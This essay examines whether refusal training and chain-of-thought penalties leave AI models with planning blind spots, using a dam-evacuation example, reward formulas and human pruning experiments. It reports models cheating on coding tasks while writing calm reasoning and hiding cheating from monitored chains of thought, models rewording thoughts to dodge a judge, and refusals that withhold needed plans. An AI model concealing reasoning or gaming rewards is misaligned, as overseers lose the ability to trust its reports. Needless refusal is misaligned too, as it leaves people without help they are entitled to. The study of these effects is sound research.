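# Do trained aversions to distressing reasoning create planning blind spots in AI models?

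## What a trained aversion is and what would count as a blind spot

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, then train them further to behave as assistants. In this further training, developers teach models to decline requests for help with weapons or fraud, and some developers also penalise what a model writes while it works through a problem, before it answers. Both practices are meant to improve safety, but a model that has learned to avoid certain subjects may also avoid them when it has to forecast a flood or plan an evacuation, which requires thinking about harm and loss.

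A *trained aversion* is a learned tendency to stop, skip or leave out a line of reasoning because of its subject. A *blind spot* is a repeated error or omission in a model's forecasts or plans that is specific to a subject and would not occur without the aversion. Whether aversions cause blind spots is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because a sentence can be missing from a model's reasoning for several reasons.

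### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a model on a large amount of mostly human-written text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts each next fragment. The resulting *base model* has learned grammar, facts and styles of argument but has no settled role. Given the first lines of a quarrel, it will continue the quarrel. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this stage as learning to simulate many characters, and later training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant.

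*Post-training* is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document it unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, because they released their data and intermediate models along with the finished ones. Their recipe has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The second is preference tuning, in which the model is trained on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and learns to write responses more like the better one. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

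For the version with 32 billion parameters, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. A model's knowledge of dams and floods comes mostly from pre-training, the long first stage. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise attributes world knowledge to pre-training and helpful behaviour to post-training. So when an assistant leaves something out, the model may well still contain that knowledge.

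The Olmo team made two main kinds of assistant from the same base model. Instruct models answer directly, while Think models first write a *chain of thought*, text in which they reason through the problem. If a model writes that a building lies twelve minutes downstream of a dam, it can use that line later when it assigns the buses.

### What developers reward and what they penalise

*Refusal training* is post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. In its plain form, it rewards the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice can depend heavily on wording. In its example, o3, an OpenAI model with this training, received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered in full when the request read like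 an engineering exercise. When the request sounded slightly more sinister, o3 went through the content policy in its chain of thought and refused.

OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

A plainly dangerous answer earns nothing, however useful it is. A curt refusal earns little. A safe partial answer with good alternatives can earn a lot. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response, so at this stage the model loses nothing for what it writes on the way there. (The fine-tuning stage before it does shape the reasoning, by supplying example chains of thought that consult the policy.)

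A *chain-of-thought penalty* is a deduction from the reward for what the chain of thought says, regardless of the answer's quality. *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example for models that read both images and text. When a request is harmful, a safe answer earns 0.6 and an unsafe one earns −1. A second language model then judges the reasoning and the answer together. If it finds harmful content in the reasoning behind a safe answer, the reward for that reasoning drops to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

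Suppose the model writes four chains of thought for one prompt, every answer is safe, and the judge flags two of the four chains. The answers all get a reward of 0.6, so training doesn't push them in any direction. The chains of thought get 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, each 0.5 above or below the mean of 0.1. The method divides that difference by the spread of the answer rewards. That spread is zero here, so the method uses its minimum of 0.1, gets ±5, and clips the result to ±3. Apart from a small correction, the push on the reasoning is as strong as the method allows, even though all four answers were safe.

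A scoring rule can also favor writing no reasoning over writing imperfect reasoning, whether or not anyone intended that. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) have a judge grade a model's reasoning and answer to a harmful request, each from 1 (no harmful help) to 5. The answer gets three quarters of the weight and the reasoning one quarter, but if the model writes no reasoning, the answer gets all the weight. By their formula, a perfect refusal scores 0.875 after middling reasoning (grade 3) and 1 after no reasoning.

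*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does require reasoning. It rewards the model for assessing in its chain of thought whether a request is malicious, and for keeping malicious content out of both the reasoning and the answer. The model could earn that reward by discussing at length whether the request is permissible while hardly addressing the problem itself.

These rules target text that would help someone do harm, not sober thought about a disaster, and Wang and colleagues soften their penalty when the request is benign. The worry about blind spots is therefore that the training spills over, either because the judge flags too much or because the model learns a broader lesson than its developers intended. Spillover is plausible because the same facts are useful for preventing harm and for causing it. For example, an engineer and a saboteur would both need to know which breach would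 drown the most people before a warning arrives.

### Distressing content, with no claim about feelings

*Distressing reasoning* here means reasoning about harm, loss, failure, death or threat, including threats to the model itself, such as a plan to replace it. The definition depends only on the content of the reasoning, so anyone can apply it without deciding whether the model feels anything.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as fear and desperation. They changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. They leave open whether the model experiences anything, and none of their results depends on the answer.

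They also come close to stating the blind-spot hypothesis when they warn that suppressing all representations of negative emotion might produce models that fail to recognise concerning situations. They add that training against the *expression* of such emotions might instead teach models to conceal them. They tested neither possibility, and the two would do quite different kinds of damage.

### Four ways to lose a thought about a dam

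Suppose a town lies below an old dam. Its emergency officer gives a model a map, a list of buildings and the number of buses, and asks for a plan in case the dam fails. One of the buildings is a care home by the river. If the dam fails at night and the sirens do not work, the water will reach the care home before any bus can. A good plan requires thinking about this case, because once someone has done so the remedy is simple: residents who cannot walk should sleep on the upper floor. Now suppose that training has discouraged the model from reasoning about deaths.

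The model may lose the thought entirely. It starts on the night-time failure, drops it, and plans for a daytime failure with working sirens. Dropping a branch of possible future actions without evaluating the rest of it is called *pruning*. The plan reads well, and in it all the buses arrive in time, but it is worse than a plan that covers the night-time failure. How much worse depends on how likely that failure is and how much preparing for it would have helped. This *lost thought* is the blind spot in the strict sense, and the officer can't tell from the text that anything is missing.

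The model may also have the thought but not write it down. Its plan moves the residents upstairs, but its chain of thought never mentions that anyone might drown. The plan is still sound despite this *unwritten thought*, but someone reading the chain of thought cannot see how the model weighed lives against cost. There is good reason to think that models can do this. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the Claude study, reports that strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) about a small training run that put pressure on written reasoning, in which the share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

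Whether a model has lost a thought or only left it unwritten depends on how hard the task is. A model can probably connect "night" and "care home" without writing out its reasoning. Assigning six buses to nine buildings under three flood timings is harder, and if the model can only do that in writing, a penalty on the writing also removes the thought.

With *skipped reasoning*, the model answers after an empty or almost empty chain of thought. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) and *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) report this in DeepSeek-R1 models on politically sensitive prompts, under the name "thought suppression". The officer gets whatever the model can produce without working anything out, such as a refusal or a stock checklist about sirens and high ground. A checklist is good enough for telling residents what to pack but not for planning the buses, so skipped reasoning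 damages the plan to the extent that the plan needed working out.

Finally, the model may reason its way through the night-time failure, the care home and the upper floor, then note that all this could help a saboteur, and decline. This is a *withheld answer*. It may be the worst of the four results for the town, since the officer has no plan, but the model's planning is intact and the officer at least knows that something is missing. Withholding can also be partial. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sensitive keywords that appear in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but not in its answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal can be separated from the other abilities of 13 open chat models with little effect on those abilities. This supports treating a plain refusal as withheld ability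 rather than lost ability. Withholding can still create a planning gap if one model declines to estimate the casualties and a second model assembles the plan without the estimate, even though neither model's reasoning failed.

The length of a model's reasoning is not enough to distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues measure what they call Thinking Length Retention, the average length of a model's reasoning after safety training divided by its average length before. This ratio would fall sharply if the model stopped reasoning on most prompts. But if its reasoning had been about equally long on every prompt and it stopped reasoning on two in every hundred, the ratio would still be 0.98. Length also can't show whether the model no longer has a thought or just doesn't write it down, so someone has to grade the plan to find out.

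### The test for a blind spot

A gap in a plan or forecast counts as a blind spot from trained aversion if it is specific to a subject, repeats across questions, is absent in a matched model without the aversion training, and does not result from missing knowledge.

Showing that a blind spot is specific to the subject of death requires a comparison task. The officer could give the model the same map, buses and deadlines and ask it to clear the valley for a film shoot. If the model leaves out the care home again, its training may have made it a worse planner in general, which would be a real problem but unrelated to the subject of death.

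A model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, and small changes of wording can reverse a response, as happened with o3. A single plan that omits a care home is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot. The omission should recur across many dam, fire and epidemic scenarios and in several phrasings. The errors should also tend in the same direction, such as estimating too few deaths.

The matched model is the hardest condition to meet. A base model is a poor comparison. Latif and colleagues tested the released versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, the finished Instruct model to 3.9% and the finished Think model to 7.6%. Post-training greatly reduced unsafe answers, but the same stages also taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the figures don't show which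 part of the training caused the drop. Yuan and colleagues came closer to a proper match. They trained two models with the same architecture, the same pre-training data and otherwise the same post-training, one with refusal training and one with their newer method. But both models had safety training of some kind, and the team scored them on about 9,000 prompts for safety and helpfulness, not for the quality of their plans.

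*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of when models decline to answer, separates three reasons for declining: the question has no answer, the model does not know the answer, or answering would conflict with human values. Omissions from plans need to be sorted in the same way, because a model that never learned how fast floodwater travels will leave the speed out even if it has no aversion to the subject. The simplest control is to put every needed fact in the prompt, as the officer did. Another is to ask for the fact on its own. If the model states the speed of the water when asked but leaves it out of the plan, the omission is not due to ignorance.

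Different kinds of evidence can meet different parts of this test. Theory can show when pruning a painful branch makes a plan worse, and by how much, but not whether any model prunes this way. Experiments on human planning and studies of *information avoidance* (choosing not to learn something that is available and relevant to a decision) show whether the pattern occurs in people, who were not trained with a reward formula. Audits of released models can establish that a gap is specific and repeats, but they seldom include a matched model for comparison. Training experiments do include one, though they usually measure the written reasoning or general test scores instead of plans. Forecasting tests come closest to the outcome that matters, because they can measure *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, if they count refusals separately from bad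 forecasts. Tests of whether models look for unwelcome evidence bear on an earlier step, since a planner who never looks at the flood map has no flood evidence to use or omit. No known experiment has trained an aversion into one of two matched models and then graded the plans of both.

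## When a cost on thinking makes a plan worse, in theory

A planner who cares only about how things turn out has no reason to avoid an unwelcome fact that is free to learn. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of the argument back through Leonard Savage and Janina Hosiasson to Frank Ramsey. An aversion can therefore make plans worse only if something penalizes the planner for having the thought. Economists who study people usually assume that this penalty is a feeling, whereas for a language model trained under a chain-of-thought penalty, it is a term in the reward.

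### Why free information cannot hurt

In the earlier example of the town below the old dam, we can say the dam has a 90% chance of holding. The evacuation plan earns 100 points if the dam holds and loses 500 if it fails. Moving the care home's beds upstairs as a backup subtracts 10 points either way, but cuts the loss from a dam failure from 500 to 50.

*without the backup: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40*

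*with the backup: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 − 10 = 75*

An officer who knows only this should move the beds. Suppose an engineer offers to find out, for free and with certainty, whether the dam will fail. The officer then leaves the beds alone and earns 100 if the dam will hold, or moves them and loses 60 if it will fail. The average is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84, which is 9 points better than 75, because the officer can act differently in the two cases.

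Good's proof covers every case of this kind. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the observation has result k. Then

*Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)*

On the left side, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, since an agent who has looked can still choose the same act every time. The two sides are equal only when the observation doesn't change what the agent should do. The proof assumes an agent with precise probabilities who updates them in the standard way. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible decision theories for them.

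Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment, or source of information, more informative than another if it allows every level of risk that the other allows, for any decision. Equivalently, according to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, someone with the better signal could produce the worse one by adding noise. Similarly, anyone with a full chain of thought could produce a censored one by deleting every line about a distressing subject such as drowning. So for an ideal reader, the censored version can't be more useful than the full one for any decision.

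Thinking differs from observing, because a planner who works through the night-time failure learns nothing new about the dam. Good answered a similar objection by treating a person's existing evidence as a record, so that consulting the record counts as an observation. Thinking can also turn up an option nobody had considered, such as the upper floor, and adding an option can't lower the value of the best one. But these arguments apply to an ideal agent. A real language model can go wrong in a long chain of thought, so it sometimes does better with less thinking.

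### Models that charge for a belief

People do turn down free medical tests, and economists have explained this by changing what the agent in their models cares about. Around 2001, Andrew Caplin, John Leahy and others built anticipatory feelings into formal models, so that hope or dread about the future counts towards a person's wellbeing today. An officer who thinks through the care home's flooding then dreads it for months. If that dread lowers the officer's wellbeing by more than the 35 points that the thought adds to the plan (75 − 40), an officer who weighs the two equally will avoid the thought.

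Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, ask which beliefs would make such a person best off over a lifetime, counting both the pleasure of looking forward to good outcomes and the harm from decisions based on rosy beliefs. They find that some optimism is nearly always best. Suppose the officer is choosing how many buses to hire. An accurate belief gives the best number, and a small error around that number does almost no harm. Halving the bias cuts the harm to about a quarter but only halves the pleasure. A little optimism therefore adds more pleasure than harm, and the best amount of optimism should shrink as mistakes become more harmful.

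A yes-or-no decision, by contrast, changes only when the estimated risk crosses a threshold. Moving the beds is worthwhile whenever the officer believes that the chance of failure is above 10/450, or about 2.2%. The officer could therefore lower their estimate from 10% to 3% to feel less distress and still make the right plan. If they lower it to 2%, they leave the beds downstairs and the plan loses all 35 points. Because a bad forecast doesn't always produce a bad plan, a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

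*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) places the distortion at the stage where a person takes in news. The person hears good or bad news, later acts on what they remember of it, and finally lives with the result. Denial means remembering bad news as good, or forgetting it. People may do this for comfort or to stay motivated, since someone who expects to succeed is more likely to keep trying. Beliefs should be most distorted where being wrong does the person little harm. People who know they have this habit will be suspicious when they remember no bad news, but they can't fully reconstruct what they have discarded, so their beliefs stay too optimistic.

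The algebra holds whenever leaving out a thought brings a benefit and the planner's behaviour responds to that benefit, whether or not the planner feels anything.

### The same charge in a training reward

In its simplest form, a chain-of-thought penalty gives

*reward = answer quality − λ × number of penalised thoughts*

where λ (lambda) is the deduction for each thought that the judge flags. Training that finds the highest reward will drop a thought if it adds less than λ to answer quality on the training tasks. In the dam example the thought about failure adds 35. With a penalty of 20, writing the thought earns 75 − 20 = 55, which beats the 40 for leaving it out, and the thought stays. With a penalty of 40 it earns only 35, and the thought goes. The model's reward has then risen by 5 points, while the plan's value to the town has fallen by 35.

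De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, deliberately built a reward of this form to save computing costs. They drew on the older idea of the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking a bit more, minus a penalty for the extra thinking. In their version, the reward rises when a chain of thought makes the correct answer more likely and falls by a fixed amount for each token, the unit of text a model produces. The model writes four chains for each question, and training keeps those that score above the average.

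The researchers tested this on two Llama models and compared it with a standard method that rewards only correct answers. On the larger model, average output fell from 215 tokens to 146, and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%. The trained models also wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones. So a penalty on thinking need not make a model worse, and it may help if it mostly removes thoughts that add little.

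That penalty was the same for every subject, however. A penalty on distressing content applies equally to useful and useless thoughts about drowning, but doesn't apply to useless thoughts about parking. It therefore selects by topic, as a blind spot requires. A penalty on length alone could make a model careless, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model careless about death in particular.

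The formula also assumes that training finds the best trade-off, but real training can miss it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simple length penalties can severely hurt accuracy, because a fixed penalty suppresses reasoning that hard problems need while leaving padding on easy ones. Something similar could happen with the dam. Suppose the model starts thinking about the night-time failure but gets as far as the upper floor only half the time. Starting the thought is then worth 17.5 points on average, so a penalty of 20 removes it, even though the finished thought is worth 35. With more practice, the model might have learned to finish the thought more often.

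Language models also differ from people in when the penalty applies. An anxious officer feels the distress of a thought while making the plan, and can decide to face it because the stakes are high. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people do apply more thought when they have more to lose. A language model is penalised only during training. In use, it has no new trade-off to make and follows the habits that earned the most reward on its training tasks. High stakes will lead it to reason about what it otherwise avoids only if some training tasks had high stakes and the model learned to recognise them.

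### Keeping the thought but not writing it

So far the model has had two choices: write the thought or lose it. It may also leave the thought unwritten and still act on it. Say this works with probability q, and that when it fails the plan has no backup. Unwritten reasoning then earns 40 + 35q and pays no penalty. It beats written reasoning when

*40 + 35q > 75 − λ, which means λ > 35(1 − q)*

The table gives the rewards for an easy inference (q = 0.8) and a hard one (q = 0.2).

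| Penalty λ | Thought written | Thought dropped | Unwritten, q = 0.8 | Unwritten, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 40 | 68 | 47 |
| 20 | 55 | 40 | 68 | 47 |
| 40 | 35 | 40 | 68 | 47 |

With the easy inference, the model stops writing the thought down once the penalty exceeds 7. At λ = 20, it earns 68 if it leaves the reasoning unwritten and 55 if it writes it out. The plan's score drops only from 75 to 68, but the chain of thought no longer mentions the failure. With the hard inference, the model keeps writing its reasoning down until the penalty exceeds 28. At λ = 40 it has stopped, and the plan's score falls to 47. A test with only easy questions would miss that loss, even if the penalty was large.

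### Why rare disasters should go first

The formula values a thought by how much it adds on the training tasks, so gaps should form where those tasks never rewarded the thought. In a small example, Feron and a co-author (2026, *side effects of length penalty in rl*) trained a small open model on maths problems and gave correct answers less credit the longer they were. The model's accuracy in competition maths held up, but its accuracy at counting the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained exactly one fell from 94% to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, it had judged whole paragraphs instead of checking each word. Each figure is based on about 100 attempts, so the drop is suggestive rather than firm. Prompting the model to go step by step brought the careful method back, so it still had the ability.

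Rare disasters are an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose the dam fails with a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, and the losses are a hundred times larger: 50,000 points without the backup and 5,000 with it. The thought is still worth 0.001 × 45,000 − 10 = 35 points. But suppose training scores each plan on one simulated night. Over 50 such nights, a dam with a 10% chance of failing will almost certainly fail at least once, while a dam with a 0.1% chance has about a 95% chance of never failing. If it never fails, the plan loses λ for the thought and 10 points for the backup every night, and gains nothing from either. In that case, training would remove a thought that is worth 35 points on average, because the dam never failed in the simulations.

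A floor on the reward does similar harm. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, so it can't go below zero. If the original dam example had such a floor, any loss would count as zero. The plan without the backup would score 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the plan with it would score 0.9 × 90 = 81. Thinking about failure would be worthless even without a penalty, because the reward would no longer distinguish a bad night from a catastrophic one.

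Economists have made a similar prediction about people, based on limited attention alone. *Lack of preparation for rare events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2018) models agents who have limited attention and must plan in advance for both normal times and a rare event. They do best when they divide their attention so that probability times expected loss is equal in the two cases. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's earlier working paper, *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011), explains that if one situation is a thousand times less likely than another, the expected loss from acting badly in it is therefore a thousand times larger. A situation that is unlikely enough gets no thought at all. The paper's example is the Fukushima nuclear accident, in which staff had to vent a reactor without electricity and found no instructions for doing so in the emergency manual. Agents prepare even less when their losses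 are capped, as a company's are by limited liability.

In *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, Sundaresan (2022) assumes that preparing costs the same for every possible event, and finds that agents then ignore the sufficiently unlikely ones. The effect can disappear if the cost of preparing for an event is proportional to its probability. A chain-of-thought penalty resembles the fixed cost, because a judge that flags mentions of drowning deducts the same amount for a one-in-ten flood as for a one-in-ten-thousand flood.

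Practice on ordinary problems may fill part of the gap. In the discussion-paper version of *Inattention to Rare Events*, people are unprepared for an unlikely situation when the best action in it is unrelated to the best action in normal times. By that reasoning, a model trained on ordinary evacuations should cope with a flood that only requires more buses, but it has had no practice in abandoning the buses and sending people upstairs.

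The gap may also be smaller than these calculations suggest, because models start from human writing, and people write far more about dams that fail than about dams that hold. A model may therefore have a strong habit of thinking about failure before any penalty is applied. The prediction is then about which thoughts a penalty would weaken first. A researcher could test it by keeping the value of the backup at 35 points, making the failure progressively rarer, and checking whether a penalised model starts leaving out the backup sooner than a matched model without the penalty.

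### Refusal training works differently

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that contain certain cues, rather than penalizing individual thoughts. If the officer's question resembles the requests that the model learned to refuse, the model may decline regardless of whether the missing thought is worth 35 points or 3,500.

The two kinds of training should therefore lead models to omit different thoughts. A model trained with a penalty should omit thoughts that added little on the training tasks. Refusal training should make a model omit thoughts that sound like a forbidden request, and a change of wording should often bring these back even though the stakes are the same, as it did with o3 and the pyrotechnic charge. The two patterns may overlap, since a judge that penalises reasoning may also react to particular words.

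The two can also combine. If refusing is the right response whatever the model thinks, then reasoning beforehand adds nothing to the reward, and even a tiny penalty on reasoning makes an empty chain of thought the best policy. This could be one origin of skipped reasoning. It would do little harm if the model skipped reasoning only on requests it ought to refuse, but it would harm planning if the model also did so on requests like the officer's. A reward like GPT-5's, which favours safe partial answers over curt refusals, gives the model an incentive to reason before answering.

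### What could pay for the thought

The same formula also gives a good reason to doubt that blind spots will form. A penalty removes a thought only if it is larger than the reward the thought brings, and developers can raise that reward. If they double the weight on answer quality, the thought about failure is worth 70 points, which is more than the penalty of 40, so the model keeps it. De Sabbata and colleagues note that developers typically train reasoning models with rewards for outcomes, so there is already some pressure to keep useful thoughts.

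The model can also find ways around the penalty. It could leave the thought unwritten, or it could write that "ground-floor residents are outside the transport window". That wording still leads it to put the same beds on the same upper floor, and a judge looking for talk of death may not penalize it. If outcome rewards are strong and such workarounds are easy to find, the likely result is a good plan with an uninformative chain of thought, not a blind spot.

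This defence works only if the reward falls when the thought is missing. De Sabbata and colleagues trained on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic questions, which all have answer keys, but an evacuation plan doesn't have one. If the grader also misses the night-time failure, it will give full marks to the plan that leaves the beds downstairs, and doubling the weight on answer quality won't help.

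Developers could instead make dams fail far more often in the training tasks than they do in reality. If the dam failed in half of the simulated nights, with the original losses, the backup would add 0.5 × 450 − 10 = 215 points, and a penalty of 40 would be far too small to remove the thought. However, a model trained that way might learn to overestimate how often dams fail.

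## Experiments on people who must plan past a painful step

The clearest evidence that a planner can stop considering a plan because it starts badly comes from people. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers played a planning game for money. They tended to stop thinking about a sequence of moves once it reached a large loss, even when the best sequence included that loss.

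### A game with a loss in the way

The game had six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes. Each of the twelve moves had a fixed payoff: a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or, for three of the moves, a large loss. The volunteers first practised until they knew the map well, then learned the payoffs. In each round they started in a random box and had to make between two and eight moves, which gave them between 4 and 256 possible sequences. Half the time they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing any results in between, which forced them to plan.

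The large loss was 70 pence for 15 of the volunteers, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15. Nothing else in the game differed between the groups. The table shows how this changed a three-move round that starts in box 3.

| Large loss | Route through the loss | Best route around it | Price of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 | 0 |
| 100 | −100 − 20 + 140 = 20 | −20 | 40 |
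| 70 | −70 − 20 + 140 = 50 | −20 | 70 |

In the 140 group, people lost no money by ignoring whatever lay behind a large loss, because there was always an equally good route around it. This also saved effort, since it removed nearly half of the sequences in this example. In the other two groups the same habit lost money, most of all in the 70 group. People who pruned only when it was harmless would have pruned less in those two groups. But Huys and colleagues found that the estimated tendency to stop after a large loss was about the same in all three.

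Players in the 70 group readily took the three-move route in the table despite its loss, but they tended to miss it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round. In rounds of four or five moves, players in general were more likely to find the best sequence if its large loss fell in the first half. So a planner who copes well with a short, painful problem may still fail when the same problem is part of a longer one.

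### The pruning equation

A player who plans fully values a move at its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation. Huys and colleagues assumed that a player's mental search may stop after any move, with probability γ (gamma), and that the player then counts everything further on as zero. On average this gives

*Q = R + (1 − γ) × best next Q*

where Q is the value the player puts on a move and R is its immediate payoff. The equation allows one γ after a large loss and another after every other move. Pruning in response to loss means that the first is higher.

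Suppose a player can take a safe 20 or a path that loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70. If the player weights the later gain by 1 − γ, then with γ = 0.1 after the loss, the player values the path at −70 + 0.9 × 140 = 56 and takes it. With γ = 0.5, the value is −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0, so the player takes the safe 20 and forgoes 50. The choice flips at a γ of about 0.36. In a pilot with a similar game, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) estimated γ at 0.45 after a large loss and 0.20 elsewhere. A player with those values would usually turn the path down.

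Whatever γ is, a player counts the loss itself in full and discounts only what comes after it, which can include further losses. If a loss of 70 leads to a further loss of 140, the path is worth −210, but a player with γ = 0.5 values it at −140. Pruning therefore makes a planner undervalue painful steps that lead to a recovery and overvalue those that lead to something worse. In the game, the harmful mistakes were missed recoveries. In the dam example, a planner that prunes would underestimate the harm of a flood that first closes the road and then cuts off the care home's electricity.

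### Ruling out short-sightedness and loss aversion

People might also avoid the path because they don't look far ahead, or because they look at everything but dislike losses more than they like gains. Huys and colleagues wrote each possibility as a formula and compared how well the formulas fitted the players' choices, with a statistical penalty for complexity.

A formula that assumed full look-ahead, with no pruning, correctly predicted 77% of the players' moves, compared with 50% for guessing, so the players were mostly planning. A formula with one stopping rate for all moves, which represents short-sightedness, fitted better. Adding a separate rate after large losses improved the fit again, and 40 of the 46 players had a higher stopping rate after large losses than after other moves. Short-sightedness alone can't explain this, because a short-sighted player would stop just as often after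 a small loss or a gain.

The best formula also included an attraction to boxes that had led to large gains in the past, and it matched 91% of choices. This attraction accounts for an odd mistake. When players were in box 6 with one move left, they could gain 20 by going to box 3, but about 40% of the time they lost 20 by going to box 1. Box 1 is next to the 140 prize, which they had no moves left to collect. Because the formula includes this attraction, the rise from 77% to 91% is not all due to pruning. The researchers also measured that rise on the same choices they had used to fit the formula.

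Loss aversion was harder to rule out. One possible sequence loses 20, loses 100 and then gains 140, for a net gain of 20. A player who ignores what follows the large loss values it at −120. A player who considers all three payoffs would value it at −120 only if losing 100 felt like losing 240. The researchers let each payoff have its own weight for each player. Full look-ahead with these weights fitted poorly, and adding a separate stopping rate after large losses still improved the fit. Adding the weights to the best formula didn't help. Players seemed to weigh the large loss only about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain.

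The finding has held up in later work, much of it by the same group. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) again found reflexive pruning after prominent losses, alongside other shortcuts such as breaking a long sequence into pieces. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015) describes one case from that study. The best five-move route from box 5 earned 70 points by taking a 70-point loss three times and the 140-point prize twice. Players most often chose a route that earned 60. Daniel and colleagues note that breaking the sequence into pieces would also favour the 60-point route, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. That route was also the second best available, so the shortcuts left players only 10 points short of the best score.

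### The link with low mood did not last

Huys and colleagues called the pruning *Pavlovian*, meaning that a loss triggers it automatically, whatever the consequences. They compared it to the behavior of pigeons, which keep pecking at a light that signals food even when each peck cancels the food. They suspected that the brain chemical serotonin was involved, because it seems to help animals and people hold back when facing punishment. Two of the researchers had earlier proposed that the same mechanism protects mood by cutting off trains of thought that lead to something unpleasant.

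The 2012 experiment offered some support, because players with more symptoms of depression pruned more after large losses, though not after other moves. But the players were healthy volunteers who averaged 3.7 on a questionnaire where severe depression starts at 30, and the researchers didn't find the link with neuroticism that they had also predicted.

*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy people on the game. Both groups pruned after large losses to about the same degree. Among the depressed participants, pruning did not vary with symptom severity. The 2015 study had not reproduced the mood link either. Together, these results leave little support for the emotional explanation, although the depressed participants had mild to intermediate depression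 and played only the 140 version, in which pruning does not lower a player's total. It is still unknown whether depressed people would keep pruning if it did.

In the formula that best fitted the same experiment, players weighed the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss, the reverse of loss aversion. Faulkner and colleagues concede that the game does not cleanly separate pruning from a taste for risk. The evidence that people prune after losses looks solid, but any estimate of γ depends on what else the formula contains.

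### Reflex or economy of effort?

Pruning may simply be sensible, because thinking takes time and a path that opens with a big loss is unlikely to turn out best. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) built a planner on this idea in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*. It extends a path by another step only when that computation is worth more than the time it takes.

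Suppose the best path so far is worth 20 points, and another path opens with a loss. The planner estimates the rest of that path at zero, but one more step of thought could change the estimate by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 70 points. The step helps only if it raises the path's total, including the loss, above 20. By their formula, the step is worth about 12 points on average after a loss of 20, 3.3 after a loss of 70, and 0.3 after a loss of 140. If it takes time worth 5 points, the planner continues after the small loss and stops after both larger ones, without any special rule about pain or anything resembling a reflex.

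In simulations of the 2012 game, this planner pruned more when the loss was larger and when it had less working memory. It also reproduced the main patterns in the players' choices. Sezener and colleagues conclude that pruning is an adaptation to limited thinking power. But they collected no new data from people, and their planner found the best two-move sequences more often than the players did.

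Researchers disagree about whether people prune less when pruning hurts their results more. Sezener and colleagues read the 2012 results as showing more pruning with larger losses. Huys and colleagues agree that players avoided the 140 loss most, but found that a single stopping rate for all three groups explained this, since losing 140 is worse than losing 70. Their reading is better supported because they fitted both possibilities to the players' choices. But with about 15 people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference in stopping rates.

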